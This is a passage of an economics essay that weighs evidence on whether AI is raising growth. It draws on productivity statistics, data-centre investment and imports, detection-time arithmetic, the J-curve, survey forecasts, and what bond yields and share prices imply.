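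The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This can't be a forecast of income, because matching even a century of 1 percent annual income growth in ten years would require growth of more than 10 percent a year. The claim is more believable for particular services, such as access to basic medical advice.

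Growth could recover without such a dramatic change. Developing economies have about six sevenths of the world's people and 60 percent of its output, so their output per head is about a quarter of the advanced level. Their output per head grew by 3.4 percent in 2025, compared with 1.6 percent in advanced economies. By the catch-up formula, that difference of 1.8 percentage points closed about 1.3 percent of the logarithmic gap that year (1.8 / ln 4).

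If poorer countries instead closed about 3 percent of the logarithmic gap each year, slightly less than Western Europe did in the Golden Age, their total output would grow by 6.8 percent a year and world growth would reach 4.9 percent, without any acceleration in the rich countries. So a recovery could come from AI that helps poorer countries use existing methods, even if AI produces few new ones at the frontier. The recovery would fade, as the original Golden Age did, because half of the gap would be gone after 23 years at that pace.

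AI would have to more than double the current pace of catch-up across most of the developing world. Since 2019, nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow their income gap with the richest countries, according to the World Bank. Better advice can help a farmer choose a fertiliser, but the farmer still has to be able to buy it and get the crop to market. About one person in nine in the global South still has no electricity. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that countries have to adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions.

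## How an acceleration would show in statistics, forecasts and markets

AI can raise output in two ways that look the same in quarterly figures. Building data centres raises demand at once, while AI that helps people produce more per hour raises how much the economy can produce. Only higher productivity can keep output growing after the construction stops, so it is very important to know which of the two is behind the recent figures.

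### What data centres add to output

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) puts AI spending in the United States at about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, counting data centres and the equipment inside them. He ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy with and without the boom, and estimated that the boom had raised American output by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026.

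The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported, and spending on imports adds to the output of the countries that supply them. Furman estimates that spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP and assumes that three quarters of the increase went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP.

Rising share prices added the same amount, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Together the two effects raised output by about 0.6 percent. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the following year and a quarter of a point the year after, according to Furman's model.

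Some earlier estimates were much higher. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that economists' estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 ranged from zero to 92 percent. Most of the disagreement was about imports. Furman himself had calculated that data centres and related investment supplied some 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, but Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* notes that such calculations do not deduct imported chips. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that the boost in the last three months of 2025 largely disappeared once economists allowed for imports.

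The boom may also have displaced other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of American GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Brainard (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* that AI's demand for capital makes borrowing more expensive for everyone else. Tariffs and the end of a factory-building boom could also explain some of the fall.

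For the world, imports and exports cancel out, so all the spending counts as output somewhere. An extra 1.3 percent of American GDP is about 0.3 percent of world output at market exchange rates. Since the increase took a little over two years, it added roughly 0.15 percentage points a year to world growth, before allowing for any investment it displaced.

### American productivity since 2019

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose by 3.7 percent and hours worked by 0.1 percent. Growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. Between 2007 and 2019 the average was 1.5 percent.

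These figures change often. Three months earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, and the bureau has since raised that to 2.1 percent. In an earlier release, the bureau cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and one new quarter of data raised the average since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, so nearly a third of the apparent pickup came from that one release.

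Few analysts credit AI with much of the pickup. In an interview reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, Furman guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. The pickup of 0.7 points a year over almost seven years adds up to nearly 5 percent, so AI would account for about a tenth of it. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the pickup mostly predates generative AI.

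There are several other possible explanations for the rise in output per hour. The economist Joe Brusuelas credits machines that firms bought during the labour shortages of the pandemic, according to Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026). Mint points to tighter immigration policy, which removed workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is low in those industries, so the national average rises when they shrink, even if no worker becomes more productive. Firms may also have worked their existing staff and machines harder. A measure from the San Francisco Federal Reserve that adjusts for this shows output per hour rising by only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025, as Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* reports.

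If AI were behind the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most where people use AI most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compared highly exposed industries such as finance and information with less exposed ones such as construction and hospitality. Output per hour grows faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady. A widening gap between their growth rates would be better evidence of an AI effect than a good quarter for the whole economy.

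Evidence from individual firms is more encouraging. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy but a gain of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains than could be measured. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, most hardly use it, and some have become less productive while their staff experiment. If a tenth of the economy became 10 percent more productive and nothing else changed, overall productivity would rise by 1 percent, which is easy to miss when spread over several years.

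### How many years of data it takes

Annual growth in American output per hour has typically varied around its average with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over n years reduces the noise to 1.3 / √n. Economists usually want a change to be at least twice as large as the noise before they take it seriously, so the time required is:

n = (2 × 1.3 / rise)²

For a rise of one percentage point, this gives about seven years. Even then, a real rise has only a 50 percent chance of passing the test, because random variation can pull the average below the threshold. An 80 percent chance takes about 14 years. World growth varies by a broadly similar amount from year to year, so the table can serve for both.

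| Lasting rise in growth | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 27 | 55 |
| 1 point | 7 | 14 |
| 1.4 points (recovery in world growth) | 3 or 4 | 7 |
| 3 points | less than 1 | 1 or 2 |

The calculation assumes that the old growth rate is known and that random variation in growth is independent from year to year. If the old rate is estimated from only 12 years of data, such as 2007–19, detecting a one-percentage-point rise takes about 15 years instead of seven. Quarterly figures help little because they cover the same years and each figure is noisier.

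By this test, the pickup since 2019 is not yet established. A difference of 0.7 points over almost seven years is about 1.4 times the noise, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve. Comparing output with jobs gives even weaker evidence. American output grew about two points faster than employment in 2025, but Mint finds a gap at least that large in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

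Explosive growth would be obvious within a year, while an offset might never show.

### The computer boom as a test case

American productivity growth was 1.3 percentage points higher in 1995–2004 than in the two decades before. According to the formula, a rise that large has an even chance of being detected after about four years, in this case by 1999, which is close to when it was detected.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. Many economists accepted this only around 1999 and 2000, after several more years of strong growth and a revision that counted software as investment. Robert Gordon still argued in 2000 that the acceleration was largely confined to the manufacture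 of computers and other durable goods.

Greenspan was right, but his success is a poor reason to trust hunches about productivity in general. People remember that he spotted a boom before it showed in the data, but forget the many others who expected booms that never came.

The investment boom also ended before the productivity boom. Technology shares collapsed in 2000, and American firms cut their spending on equipment over the next two years. But output per hour kept growing fast until about 2004, probably because firms were still learning to use what they had already bought. After ten years of faster growth, output per hour was about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

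A slump in data-centre spending would not prove that AI had failed to raise productivity. It might even make it easier to tell whether AI had done so, since the statistics would no longer mix the effect of using AI with the effect of building data centres for it.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that new technologies distort the productivity statistics in a predictable way. To benefit from a technology such as AI, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and clean up their data. This takes paid hours, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as output.

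Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day. For a year, five of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's methods, so daily output falls to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The next year all 100 return to normal work, and the new methods let each of them make 10 percent more. Output rises from 95 to 110, so measured productivity rises by 16 percent, although people have become only 10 percent more productive. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, a little like the letter J.

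For total factor productivity in a whole economy, the distortion is roughly:

growth missed = (hidden investment / output) × its growth − (income from hidden capital / output) × its growth

Hidden capital means the new methods and skills that firms have built up. Suppose firms spend 2 percent of output on building it, and this spending grows by 30 percent a year. The existing hidden capital earns 1 percent of output and grows by 20 percent a year. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives 0.6 and 0.2, and the statistics understate growth by the difference, 0.4 percentage points. Years later, the spending may be 4 percent of output but growing by only 3 percent a year, while hidden capital earns 5 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year. The difference is then 0.12 − 0.5, or about −0.4, so the statistics overstate growth by about as much as they once understated it.

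Brynjolfsson believes that the United States has started up the steep part of the curve. In early 2026 he estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that a "harvest phase" was beginning, as reported in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He based this partly on output growth of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. Official figures published on 20 February put that growth at 1.4 percent, a rate partly due to a government shutdown. Brynjolfsson also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, according to The Decoder.

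The J-curve is a sensible account of how firms adopt technology, and it gives a good reason not to dismiss AI for its small gains so far. It is much less useful for judging whether an acceleration has begun, because it is consistent with both weak productivity while firms are investing and strong productivity afterwards. Aggregate productivity alone therefore can't count against the theory. Better evidence would come from direct measures of how much firms spend on reorganisation, or from faster productivity growth in industries exposed to AI than in the rest.

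### Output that the statistics miss

Some gains from AI might never appear in GDP. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* points out that the American national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to infer its effect from industry data. The study finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

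Free chatbots and other free services are the most familiar gap in GDP. If 150 million Americans each got 500 dollars a year of value from free AI, the total would be 75 billion dollars, or about 0.24 percent of a 31-trillion-dollar economy. Counting it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to growth once, not every year. Gains missing from GDP also explained little of the slowdown after 2004.

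Rapid improvements in quality could matter more. Suppose people spend 0.5 percent of GDP on AI subscriptions, and each year the same fee buys a service twice as good. If the price index treats it as the same product, measured growth is too low by between a third and a half of a percentage point a year. This applies only to AI that consumers buy for themselves. When a firm uses better AI to make more cars, the extra cars show up in output even if the AI is measured incorrectly.

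Services are harder to measure because statisticians often estimate their output from revenue. If a lawyer uses AI to draft contracts and charges half as much, revenue from the same number of contracts falls by half. Without a good price index for contracts, the figures would show the lawyer producing less. Soto and colleagues list this problem among the reasons AI's effects are hard to measure, and it affects some of the industries that use AI most.

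Falling prices also shrink a product's weight in GDP, even when statisticians measure everything correctly. If the price of a service that accounts for 1 percent of spending halves each year, and people respond by buying 41 percent more each year (an elasticity of substitution of about one half), spending on it falls by 29 percent a year. The service adds about 0.3 points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.15 in the third. The total gain is only about 1 percent, however long this continues.

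That isn't really an error, because prices reflect what people would pay for a little more of something, and people with plenty of a service will pay little for more of it. Valuing everything at old prices instead gives absurd results. At 1970s transistor prices, the chips in today's phones would be worth more than the rest of the economy combined. Someone could use such prices to claim that explosive growth had already happened, even though rent and medical care had not become any cheaper.

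None of these gaps could hide explosive growth in ordinary goods and services. If the United States economy grew 30 percent a year, its output would rise by more than 9 trillion dollars annually, and much of that would have to be things that people buy.

### What forecasters expect

In the most detailed recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast American growth under different assumptions about AI. They collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

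Participants forecast average yearly growth in real GDP for the five-year periods ending in 2030 and 2050. They gave a median estimate and, for some questions, 10th and 90th percentile estimates. They then repeated the forecasts under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does the work as cheaply and reliably as they do. The scenarios didn't specify how quickly firms would adopt AI, so participants had to judge that for themselves.

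The table gives each group's median forecast. The ranges run from the median low estimate to the median high one.

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 2.5 percent | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 | 3.0 percent | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.5 percent | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
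| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 | 2.8 percent | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

All four groups expect growth close to its recent rate but somewhat faster than most official American forecasts, which are around 2 percent. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent.

The forecasts for rapid AI are more surprising. The models of automation reviewed earlier imply very fast growth if machines can do nearly all work cheaply, yet the median economist expects 3.5 percent growth even 15 years or more after AI has reached that point. That rate would be high for the United States today but lower than the 4.1 percent it averaged in 1951–73. In their written answers, economists cited slow adoption of earlier technologies, limited energy and chips, ageing and political conflict. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker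 reasons to expect so little change by the late 2040s. I suspect some participants found the scenario hard to take literally.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI will improve. New benchmark results alone are therefore unlikely to settle the argument.

Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and less often cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location changed the results little, but no adjustment can correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who took part. The survey also closed before most of the AI progress of 2026.

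AI researchers have mostly answered questions about AI's abilities rather than economic growth. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. Turning that date into a growth forecast requires the economic assumptions that the groups above disagree about.

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have bet 400 dollars on how fast American productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Average growth since 2019 favours Brynjolfsson so far. But the bet counts productivity growth from any cause, so he could win because of pandemic-era automation rather than AI.

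### Interest rates and share prices

Bond prices offer a forecast from people with a good deal more than 400 dollars at stake. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to make growth much faster, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would already be high. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. If most people felt this way, rates would have to rise until enough of them were willing to lend. The standard equation is:

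real interest rate = impatience + dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth in consumption per head

If impatience adds one percentage point to the real interest rate and the parameter for people's dislike of uneven consumption equals 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. An expected catastrophe would also raise rates, because people who think they will die soon have little reason to save either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore read low real rates as a sign that markets expect neither very fast growth nor catastrophe soon.

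Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2 percent for most of 2025, far below the level that explosive growth would imply. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate late that year. By the end of October 2026, the rate stood at 3.75 to 4 percent, and economists expected a rise in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *إنتاجية العاملين في الولايات المتحدة تقفز 3.6 % خلال الربع الثالث*. The expected rise mainly reflected inflation, which the war in the Middle East had worsened, so it is weak evidence about long-run growth.

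Low interest rates are fairly good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as likely, but very little evidence about whether they give it a 2 percent chance or a 10 percent one. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that explosive growth will begin within about ten years. A payment of 100 dollars in 30 years would then be worth almost nothing if the growth came, because people would be many times richer, and as much as before if it didn't. A bond that promises this payment should therefore lose about 10 percent of its price, which would raise its yearly yield by only 0.35 percentage points. Ordinary news moves yields by more than that. A 50 percent chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be much harder to overlook.

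The equation also assumes that the people who buy bonds expect to share in the growth. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, everyone else would have no reason to stop saving. Investors may also be wrong about future growth, or may not have thought much about it.

Interest rates could also rise for reasons other than people expecting to be richer. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that heavy AI investment puts upward pressure on rates by increasing the demand for capital, according to Newsmax's *Warsh Bets on AI Boom to Justify Fed Rate Cuts* (2026). Kevin Warsh, who has since become the Fed's chairman, argued for lower rates because he expected AI to hold down prices. Both effects are possible, but AI has so far pushed prices up. Carollo and colleagues found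 that demand for memory chips and other data-centre inputs had risen enough to raise overall inflation.

Share prices suggest more optimism about AI than bond prices do. Seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. But share prices reflect the profits of particular companies, which can rise sharply without much change in total output. A firm whose profits rose by 1 percent of GDP would be among the most valuable in history, even if most of that money came from its competitors.

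Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use technology companies' investment to work out how large a productivity boom would justify it. The five largest American technology firms invested 380 billion dollars in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026. Spending that much would risk bankruptcy unless their profits grew to match. The method shows what the companies are betting on, but such bets can fail. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms correctly expected internet traffic to grow and laid enormous amounts of fibre-optic cable, but many of them still went bankrupt.
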